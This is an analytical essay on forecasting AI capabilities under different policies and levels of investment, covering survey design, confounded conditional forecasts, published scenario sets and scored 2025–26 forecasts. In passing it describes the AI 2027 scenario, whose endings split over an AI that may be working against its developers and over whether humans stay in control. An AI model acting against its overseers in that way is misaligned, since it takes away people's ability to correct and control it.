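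One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed restricting publication instead, arguing that most past advances spread because researchers gave them away, as Google did with the Transformer. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers can say would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Such restrictions would also change the gaps, because all developers would progress more slowly and those without access to the leaders' methods would fall further behind.

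### What the shape of the gap means for forecasts

The gap between two scenarios can keep growing, level off, or rise and then fall.

| Shape | When to expect it | How to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Growth stays slower in one scenario, the measure has no ceiling, and there is little copying | Make separate forecasts for later years |
| Levels off | Developers copy with a steady delay, or a single cut in investment is followed by normal growth | Make one forecast and shift its dates by the expected delay |
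| Rises, then falls | The measure has a ceiling, or a restriction ends and developers catch up | Forecast several dates, including ones in the middle |

A forecaster who asks about too few dates could miss a gap that grows and then shrinks. In the example of week-long tasks, the success rates under the scenarios are the same in year 2, differ by 29 percentage points in year 5, and differ by only three points in year 10. Someone who asked only about years 2 and 10 would conclude that the policy hardly matters.

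Early data can't show whether a gap will close later. In the copying example, the gap is the same for the first two years whether or not the restricted developer can copy. Forecasters therefore have to rely on evidence about what could close a gap, such as how quickly open models have matched closed ones or whether chips would keep accumulating during a pause.

If a restriction might collapse, a single average forecast can also be misleading. For Plan A in 2040, an average forecast would combine a world where AI is still below the agreed ceiling with one where it may have passed the ceiling years earlier, and would describe neither. Forecasters could instead estimate the chance that the deal survives and make a separate forecast for each case.

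## Asking experts and forecasters conditional questions

The models described so far give a different forecast for each set of assumptions, leaving planners to decide which assumptions to believe. A panel of experts and forecasters can weigh the assumptions and give one answer for each scenario. None of the main panels has yet forecast the same AI capability at several dates under different policies and levels of investment, so they have not tested whether such forecasts agree at first and diverge later. Several surveys have come close, and their results and problems suggest how to design a better one.

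### A direct test

An adequate test needs forecasts of one capability on at least three dates, under all four combinations of two governance conditions and two investment conditions. For example, forecasters could predict the 50% time horizon of the best publicly available AI at the end of 2028, 2030 and 2034. The governance conditions could be that the US and China either enforce a cap on training runs from January 2027 or adopt no binding limit before 2035. The investment conditions could be that the largest data center builders either raise their capital spending by 30% a year or halve it in 2027 and hold it there. The combinations matter because a training cap might make little difference if companies couldn't have paid for larger runs anyway.

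Forecasts for two dates are not enough to distinguish a delayed effect from an immediate one. The table gives the gap between two scenarios, in doublings of the time horizon, for several kinds of effect. The first two rows assume that the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, and the third uses the compute-only model of Whitfill and colleagues.

| Effect of the policy or budget | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years |
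|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows after a two-year delay | 0 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Progress slows at once | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Chip orders stay at half the planned level | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first pattern supports the hypothesis. If progress slows at once, the forecasts also move further apart over time, but they already differ more than threefold after two years. If chip orders stay at half the planned level, the forecasts agree at first but always differ by less than a factor of two. Forecasts can reasonably be said to agree if they differ by no more than one doubling, the usual error of a METR measurement. A gap above one doubling after two years would therefore count against early agreement. A gap that was below one doubling after eight years, or smaller than it was after four, would count against later divergence.

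Forecasters should give distributions, for instance as 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, because two scenarios can have the same median while one has a much larger chance of an extreme outcome. Giving those three percentiles for four scenarios and three dates takes 36 numbers. Forecasters should also estimate the probability of each scenario and give an unconditional forecast, so that researchers can check whether the answers are consistent.

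Researchers can assign each forecaster one scenario at random or ask everyone about all four. Random assignment requires many more people. Suppose forecasters' answers have a standard deviation of two doublings and the true gap between two scenarios is half a doubling. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 250 forecasters for each scenario. If the same people answer for both scenarios and their answers are strongly correlated (0.9), about 25 forecasters in total are enough.

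Forecasters who are asked about all four scenarios may exaggerate the differences, because being shown four scenarios suggests that the scenarios ought to matter. They may also stay too close to their first answer. A fixed order gives everyone the same starting point, but researchers then can't tell how much the order affected the answers. A good compromise is to choose each person's first scenario at random and then ask about the other three. Researchers could use all the answers to estimate the gap between scenarios, and compare only people's first answers to check for these biases.

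### What panels have asked so far

The largest regular source of expert forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe monthly surveys of 339 experts. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and members of the public. Each survey is called a wave, and three of the waves are especially relevant:

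- Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers wave 4, from November and December 2025.
- Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers wave 8, from April and May 2026.
- Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers wave 9, from May and June 2026.

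*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. About 20 people took part, and five or six answered each question on average. AI Impacts has run larger surveys of AI researchers. Its 2022 survey drew 738 responses (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), and the next drew 2,778 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

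| Source | What the question fixed | What people forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, wave 4 | Nothing | Data center capacity, coding scores |
| Forecasting Research Institute, wave 8 | No policy or budget | Time horizons, date of human-level AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute, wave 9 | Slow or rapid AI progress | Catastrophes, cybercrime, authoritarianism |
| Karger and colleagues | AI progress, and six policies | Growth, employment, inequality |
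| Metaculus | Policies and coordination between labs | Mainly the number of leading developers |
| AI Impacts | Fewer inputs in the past | Past AI progress |

Most conditional questions in these studies ask respondents to assume a speed of AI progress and predict its consequences. Testing the hypothesis requires questions that fix a policy or a budget and ask how AI would progress. Sarma and colleagues recommended such questions in April 2026, but the panel's next waves did not include them. Wave 10 again assumed rapid AI progress and asked about benefits such as longer lives (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

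### Capability forecasts without a policy or budget

In wave 8, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

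Panelists had to make their own assumptions about policy and spending. Someone who answered 2037 might think the technology is difficult, or might expect strict regulation or a fall in investment. The published medians don't separate these reasons.

The panel has also forecast investment and regulation, but in separate questions. In wave 4, the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with 36 in 2024. The International Energy Agency's projections ranged from 62 to 108 gigawatts. In wave 9, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel could quite easily turn these into conditional questions, for example by asking for the time horizon in 2030 if capacity reaches 62 gigawatts and if it reaches 108.

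### Consequences of slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 fixed AI progress, but it is still somewhat useful because it shows how experts' answers for two scenarios can change with the date. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert gave these forecasts of yearly losses.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
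| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

The forecasts diverge, but on a log scale about half of the 2031 gap already exists in 2026. The experts answered in May and June 2026, so the two scenarios had only about six months to separate. One likely explanation is that forecasters who assume rapid progress by 2030 also infer that AI is already more dangerous than it seems. Cybercrime is not an AI capability, so these figures don't test the hypothesis, but they suggest that experts don't automatically give similar answers for early dates.

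Here too, whether the forecasts diverge depends on how the difference is measured. Wave 9 defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe related to AI by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. The gap grows from about one percentage point to eight, but the ratio falls from about 12 to 5.

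Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected yearly GDP growth of 2.5% in 2025–2029 unconditionally and 3.3% with rapid AI progress. For 2045–2049, they expected 2.5% and 3.5%. The difference in growth rates rises only from 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, but by 2050 it makes the economy 25% larger than in the unconditional forecast. A reader could therefore cite the same answers as evidence of a stable gap, based on growth rates, or of a widening one, based on the size of the economy.

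### Questions that fix a policy or an input

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. One was a "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which the US government would spend 0.4% of GDP a year, or about $120 billion in 2025, on AI research and infrastructure. Another was a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy users of electricity for AI. The spending program is close to a condition about investment and the tax to one about governance, but participants estimated their effects on GDP growth and employment, not on AI. The median economist expected the spending program to raise annual growth by 0.2 percentage points by 2030 and the tax to have no effect. A tax could slow AI without visibly changing GDP by 2030, so these answers can't replace a forecast of capabilities.

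The AI Pathways workshop came closer to forecasting AI development under different policies. Participants estimated the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030, meaning that each had trained a model with at least a tenth of the compute used for the first transformative AI. The median forecasts were 51% and 68%, presumably 51% with policies on AI hardware and 68% without them. The number of developers who can keep up could change even if the best AI did not. Only five or six people answered each question, so replacing one or two of them could also have moved the median considerably.

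AI Impacts asked its question in the right direction, but about the past. Respondents imagined a past with less of one input and estimated how much less AI would have progressed. The 2022 medians were:

| Change to the past | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half the research effort | 25% |
| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
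| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

The questions did not define a scale for progress, so the answers are hard to compare with a model. In the compute-only model, a developer with half the research compute throughout the decade would end up with a time horizon about 46% shorter. Measured in doublings, the loss would be only about 5%, because time horizons that double every 7 months double about 17 times in a decade, and the developer would lose 0.9 of those doublings. The median answer for funding, 35%, is between these two figures. Researchers may believe in strong feedback from funding, or many of them may have been thinking of capability on something other than a log scale.

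The answer for hardware is clearer. If costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, the fall would have been roughly half as large on a log scale. Even if this also halved the growth of compute, the compute-only model would imply a loss of about 50%, less than the 60% that researchers gave. They evidently thought cheap computing had been very important. When Grace and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023, hardware again had the largest estimated effect, but many more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misunderstood the questions.

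*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a more extreme question, about unlimited computing resources, which 51.2% of participants expected to at least double the rate of AI progress. None of these questions about inputs gives a sequence of dates, so the answers are evidence about how much inputs matter but not about how soon they matter.

In a smaller pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical scenarios. The aim was to learn how to interpret tests of AI's ability to do AI research, not to compare policies or budgets.

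### Why a conditional forecast is not an estimate of a policy's effect

Even a panel that asked exactly the right conditional questions could get a misleading answer, because governments and investors respond to AI progress. Suppose fast progress has a 40% chance. Strict rules pass with 50% probability if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow, and they have no effect on progress. The probabilities of the four possible outcomes are:

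| | Strict rules | No strict rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Slow progress | 12% | 48% | 60% |
| Total | 32% | 68% | 100% |

The chance of fast progress is 20/32, or 62.5%, if strict rules pass and 20/68, or 29%, if they don't. Both forecasts are correct, but a reader who assumed the rules caused the difference would conclude that strict rules more than double the chance of fast progress.

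The same inference can hide a real effect. Suppose strict rules prevent fast progress 53% of the time when they pass in a world heading for it. The chance of fast progress given strict rules then falls to about 29%, the same as without them. Forecasts for the two conditions would agree, and the rules would seem to have no effect.

It can also make forecasts seem to agree early and diverge later, as in the hypothesis, even when the rules have no effect. Suppose time horizons double 3 times a year if progress is fast and 1.7 times a year if it is slow. With the original numbers, the average forecast is 2.5 doublings a year given strict rules and 2.1 without them. The forecasts differ by a factor of 1.3 after one year, which is within measurement error, and by a factor of 4.4 after five years. The only sign of the problem is that forecast capabilities are higher under the stricter rules.

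There would be no such warning for investment, because investors spend more when AI progresses quickly. Suppose high spending continues with 90% probability if progress is fast and 50% if it is slow, and again has no effect on progress. The chance of fast progress is then 55% given high spending and 12% otherwise. Conditional forecasts therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of investment and understate the effect of restrictions. If a panel found a much larger gap between its investment scenarios than between its governance scenarios, this bias could be part of the reason.

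The panels' existing comparisons have the same problem. Karger and colleagues note that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, so the gap between forecasts is not due to AI progress alone. A policy scenario can also include the policy's cause. In one story from the AI Pathways workshop, terrorists use a model at the level of GPT-5 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the outcry leads to an international ban on the largest training runs. A forecaster who assumes this ban must also assume that AI was already capable enough for the attack.

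### How to ask about the effect itself

The easiest improvement is to fix the date of the policy. If the rules can pass at any point before 2030, they could be a response to alarming progress in 2028. Specifying that they start next month excludes that possibility. It doesn't completely solve the problem, because officials could still be responding to something they already know and forecasters don't, as with the security problem that led to the June 2026 shutdown.

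A question can also state the background facts that affect both policy and progress, such as the best time horizon on the day before the rules start, the rate of recent progress and whether there has been a serious accident. In the example with strict rules, the false gap of 33 percentage points would disappear if forecasters already knew whether progress was fast. The method works only if the question states every important fact that lawmakers respond to.

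These facts have to come before the policy, or the question may exclude part of the effect it is supposed to measure. Karger and colleagues asked about the effect of the AI Manhattan Project a second time, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. Such a project would mainly work by speeding up AI, but the assumption already largely fixes how capable AI is in 2030. The answer, an extra 0.3 percentage points of yearly growth, therefore leaves out much of what the project might achieve.

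The most direct approach is to ask about an intervention. Karger and colleagues told participants to judge each policy "in isolation" and to ignore the political or other conditions under which it might pass. A capability question could go further and specify that a coin toss decides whether a training cap starts on January 1, 2027. Because the toss doesn't depend on AI progress, the cap would be no evidence of how fast AI is progressing, and the difference between forecasts with and without the cap would estimate its effect.

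The wording should also make clear that companies and governments can respond after the coin toss. A cap might lead companies to spend less, move abroad or put more effort into algorithms, and these responses are part of the cap's effect. If some forecasters include them and others assume everything else stays the same, their answers will not be comparable.

It would be useful to ask both kinds of question, because the difference between the answers would show how much of the gap in the first kind came from reading the rules as a sign of fast progress. In the example where the rules have no effect, forecasters would report a gap of 33 points when the question assumed that the rules passed, and no gap when a coin flip decided whether they passed.

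### Conditions that never occur

At most one of the four scenarios in a direct test will happen, so researchers can never score most of the answers. The problem is worst for unlikely combinations, because a forecaster who expects rewards for accuracy has little reason to think hard about them. For example, if strict rules have a 32% chance, a fall in spending has a 25% chance and the two are independent, there is only an 8% chance of both.

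One way to address this problem is to reward good reasoning. Karger and colleagues paid participants by the hour and offered prizes for the best written explanations, including ten $500 prizes for experts. Another is to choose more likely conditions, such as data center capacity above or below the panel's median forecast. Each condition then has about a 50% chance by the panel's estimate. However, the two scenarios are closer together, and capacity above the median is still partly a sign of fast progress. Including a date only a year or two away would at least let researchers score the forecasts for one scenario soon.

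Even an accurate forecast for the scenario that happens can't confirm a causal estimate, because the other scenarios remain unobserved.

### Vague conditions and disputed probabilities

Conditions need exact definitions, but even exact definitions can produce odd results. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were shut down in June 2026, two days after wave 9 closed. Under the survey's question, the shutdown did not count as restricting a release because both models were already available. If researchers used that question as a governance condition, they could classify a world with a major government intervention as unrestricted.

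The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios are harder to interpret because they combine many capabilities. In Karger and colleagues' slow scenario for 2030, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than all freelance programmers, writes prize-quality books and helps in any home or factory. Progress could easily be rapid in software and slow in robotics. By late 2026, the best AI systems could already complete half of the METR tasks that take a person about a work week, so someone asked to assume slow progress has to decide whether to assume that software stops improving or to give robotics more weight. Participants had to make that decision themselves, because they chose the scenario that matched best overall.

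The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used similar scenarios in its first wave. It asked experts what percentage of the panelists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match, and the average answer was 23%. The organizers first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, which led to a dispute in late 2025. Critics pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability.

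For example, suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The forecaster expects 80% of the panel to recognize it if it happens, and 10% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The average expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%, but the most likely share is 10%. The forecaster could reasonably answer 10%, 20% or 24%, depending on how they read the question. At least one panelist later admitted misreading the question.

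The organizers corrected the report to describe expected shares of the panel. They defended the question itself because researchers can count votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress and that panelists had no slower option. The organizers replied that the slow scenario would still be the best match if progress were even slower, and noted that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario.

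Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities instead. On average, their economists gave the rapid scenario 14%, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. But when the researchers combined these probabilities with the conditional and unconditional forecasts, 11–21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, implied impossible distributions. A direct test would need forecasts for more combinations, so it should include automatic consistency checks and let forecasters revise their answers.

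The question also has to take the same form in every scenario, because the form can affect the answers. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents how likely AI was to outperform humans at every task by certain years, and asked the other half in what years that probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17.

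## Comparing published scenarios and checking forecasts against outcomes

No panel has yet run the direct test, but several organizations have published sets of AI scenarios, and we can now score some forecasts from 2025. The scenario sets show when their writers chose to make the futures diverge. We can also compare the size of ordinary errors in the scored forecasts with the gaps that forecasters expect policies and budgets to cause.

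### When published scenarios diverge

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Both versions share the same text until late 2027, so AI capabilities are identical for about two and a half years. The の split comes when the characters have to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against them. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached the race ending, then added the slowdown as a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. After the split, AI becomes superintelligent within about a year in both versions, and the endings differ mainly in whether humans stay in control.

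The endings of *AI 2027* agree until the decision that separates them, so their early agreement is not evidence that policy acts slowly. If the scenario had put that decision in 2026, the endings would have diverged then. The early agreement in *AI 2040*, where the paths with and without a US–China deal agree for about three years, is not evidence of slow policy effects either.

Other sets of scenarios start from uncertainty about the technology. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, sorts its scenarios for 2030 into four classes, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, differ in how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, has five scenarios that follow three trajectories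 of AI progress. By 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most humans at most of them if progress continues, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them if progress takes off.

| Scenario set | What differs | When capabilities diverge | Capability gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | One decision about a suspect AI | Late 2027 | Small, since both endings reach superintelligence |
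| AI 2040 | A US–China deal | Around 2030 | Just opening |
| OECD | Speed of progress | From the start | Large |
| Government Office for Science | Speed of progress and five other uncertainties | From the start | Large between trajectories |
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed and concentration | From the start, where speed differs | Large where speed differs |

Scenarios that assume different speeds of progress diverge early because a difference in growth rates has an immediate effect. With doubling times of 3.6 and seven months, forecasts differ threefold after a year.

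The British scenarios exclude any action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see how it would perform in each future. They do vary in how much countries cooperate. International standards keep AI mostly secure in Augmented Growth, while cooperation is notably weaker in Transformation Economy. Both scenarios follow the middle trajectory, so AI is about equally capable in each. The office chose this design to contrast jobs, profits and security at one level of capability, and it did not conclude that international agreements leave capabilities unchanged. The office also gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

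To build the set, the office chose five uncertainties in 2023, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most diverse and informative. Selecting for contrast produces scenarios that are far apart at the target date, regardless of how much the most likely futures differ. Any scenario share calculated from such a set would be too high.

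Comparing scenarios is more useful if we start with how each policy would affect AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers two ways the US could slow down: the government could restrict inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research, or companies could keep building at the same rate but test new models for longer before release. Only restricting inputs slows the growth of capabilities. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow US companies closely. If US companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries' best AI might hardly change.

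### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months, including some Todd made as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The table includes FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

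| What the forecast was about | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most panelists | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
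| Revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027 | $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median answer was off by about 28 years. Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most other panelists' but still much too low.

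Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, what they predicted for the next six months generally took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was also among the most accurate. Events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, which puts them about two to five months behind the scenario 18 months after its publication. Its writers had picked 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later.

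Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and that is what happened. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also underestimated how quickly a low percentage score can rise. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

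Extrapolating METR's original trend would have led to a similar error. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. With a doubling every seven months, the best model 18 months later would have had a time horizon of about 11 hours. By autumn 2026, the best models had reached about a work week, nearly four times as long. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original report had mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points. That faster trend would have given a better forecast, but readers had good reason to give it limited weight because there was so little data.

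The error is smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 by definition. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 167 or 168 in November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The forecast was therefore about six points too low, which is roughly five or six months of progress at the forecast rate. Someone who expected a return to the older rate of 6 points a year would have forecast about 157, which is 17 points too low. By Naam's rule of thumb, 17 points is more than three doublings of the time horizon.

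thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team also had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate was 1.9 times.

Most of these dozen failures happened because forecasters gave too little weight to the faster trend, so we shouldn't count them as separate. The size of the miss also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in one of its four measures. That measure uses a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Naam also finds that the length of real tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied, so forecasters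 may have overestimated progress on useful work, as opposed to benchmarks.

Forecasts of compute were far more accurate than forecasts of capability. Dean forecast for the AI 2027 project that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, and the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that lead times would slow the growth of compute. This has not happened at OpenAI so far, but OpenAI's own plans showed no slowdown before about 2028, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong. Since forecasters got the amount of compute roughly right, most of their error about capability must have come from misjudging what developers could do with it.

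### The break in pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. All the figures come from one set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

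*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times faster. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten.

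The early part of the chart may look too flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it could not have produced a sharp fall in 2026.

Steady growth in compute can't explain the break. Loss falls as a power of effective compute, so when compute grows at a constant rate, loss falls a little less each year. For loss to fall seven times faster, the continuous growth rate of effective compute has to rise at least sevenfold. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year before the break, it would have to grow more than 10,000-fold a year afterward, which is implausible. But if effective compute for pretraining had been growing only 1.3-fold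 a year, growth of about sixfold a year would be enough.

The second case is plausible because OpenAI had apparently struggled with pretraining. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of stored-up research and unused compute within a few months. That is an overhang by the definition used for pauses, although no government had imposed restrictions. OpenAI similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation.

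The long-run average also fits gw's account. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or a little under 0.06 a year. That is faster than the rate before the break and less than half the rate after it. If gw is right, the slow years and the fast months belong to one trend, and the fast phase should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Alternatively, AI itself may have begun to find better pretraining methods. OpenAI says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and it thinks a very rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

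Anthropic's data suggest a company-specific cause. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

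Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out reinforcement learning and the reasoning a model does before answering. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison for several OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
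| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke from its trend, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss.

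These data are a problem for forecasts that derive capability from the growth of compute, including the compute-only model of Whitfill and colleagues. OpenAI's compute kept growing while its pretraining barely advanced, and its models improved anyway because the company put effort into reinforcement learning. Pretraining then advanced in a burst. A forecaster who knew OpenAI's total compute for every month could not have predicted when either gain would arrive. The compute-only model might still be right about averages over five or ten years, because gains from different methods have time to even out. It is much less reliable over one or two years, the period when forecasts should agree if the hypothesis is correct.

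*AI 2027* was nearly right about the pace of capabilities but expected some of the best-known models of 2026 to need far more compute than they did. In the scenario, the leading company's flagship model at the end of 2025 takes 4 × 10^27 operations to train. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26, which is less than a fortieth as much, and that many took far less than that. The largest models may have used more.

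Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits to loss and cross each one only once they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much such a limit could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, index scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35–75%). If that carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. At 14 points a year, scenarios with and without a binding limit would be about 7 points apart after one year, or 1.3 doublings of the time horizon. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, especially if companies responded to the limit by concentrating entirely on later stages of training.

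### Forecast errors compared with scenario gaps

The table compares the error in forecasts with the gaps that different policies and budgets would cause, both measured in doublings of the time horizon after 18 months. The error comes from extrapolating METR's original trend from o3, and the gaps come from the examples in earlier sections.

| Source of the difference | Doublings after 18 months | Ratio |
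|---|---|---|
| Error in the trend forecast from April 2025 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Usual error of one METR measurement | 1 | 2 |
| Companies halve chip orders or hold spending flat | 0 | 1 |
| Growth halves after a two-year delay | 0 | 1 |
| Growth halves at once, from a 7-month doubling time | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Growth halves at once, from a 3.6-month doubling time | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| A research ban slows progress tenfold | 4.5 | 23 |

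Over this period, the forecast error is larger than the effect of any spending cut, and larger than the effect of a policy that immediately halves growth from the historical rate. In both cases, relying on the old trend would have caused a larger error than assuming the wrong policy. Only the most drastic measures, or a halving of today's faster growth, would have an effect larger than the forecast error.

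Agreement between forecasts for different scenarios therefore shows that forecasters expect a policy or budget to act slowly, but not that their shared forecast is accurate. In 2025 the shared forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four. A single near-term forecast is little help if a planner still has to prepare for a wide range of capabilities at the same dates.

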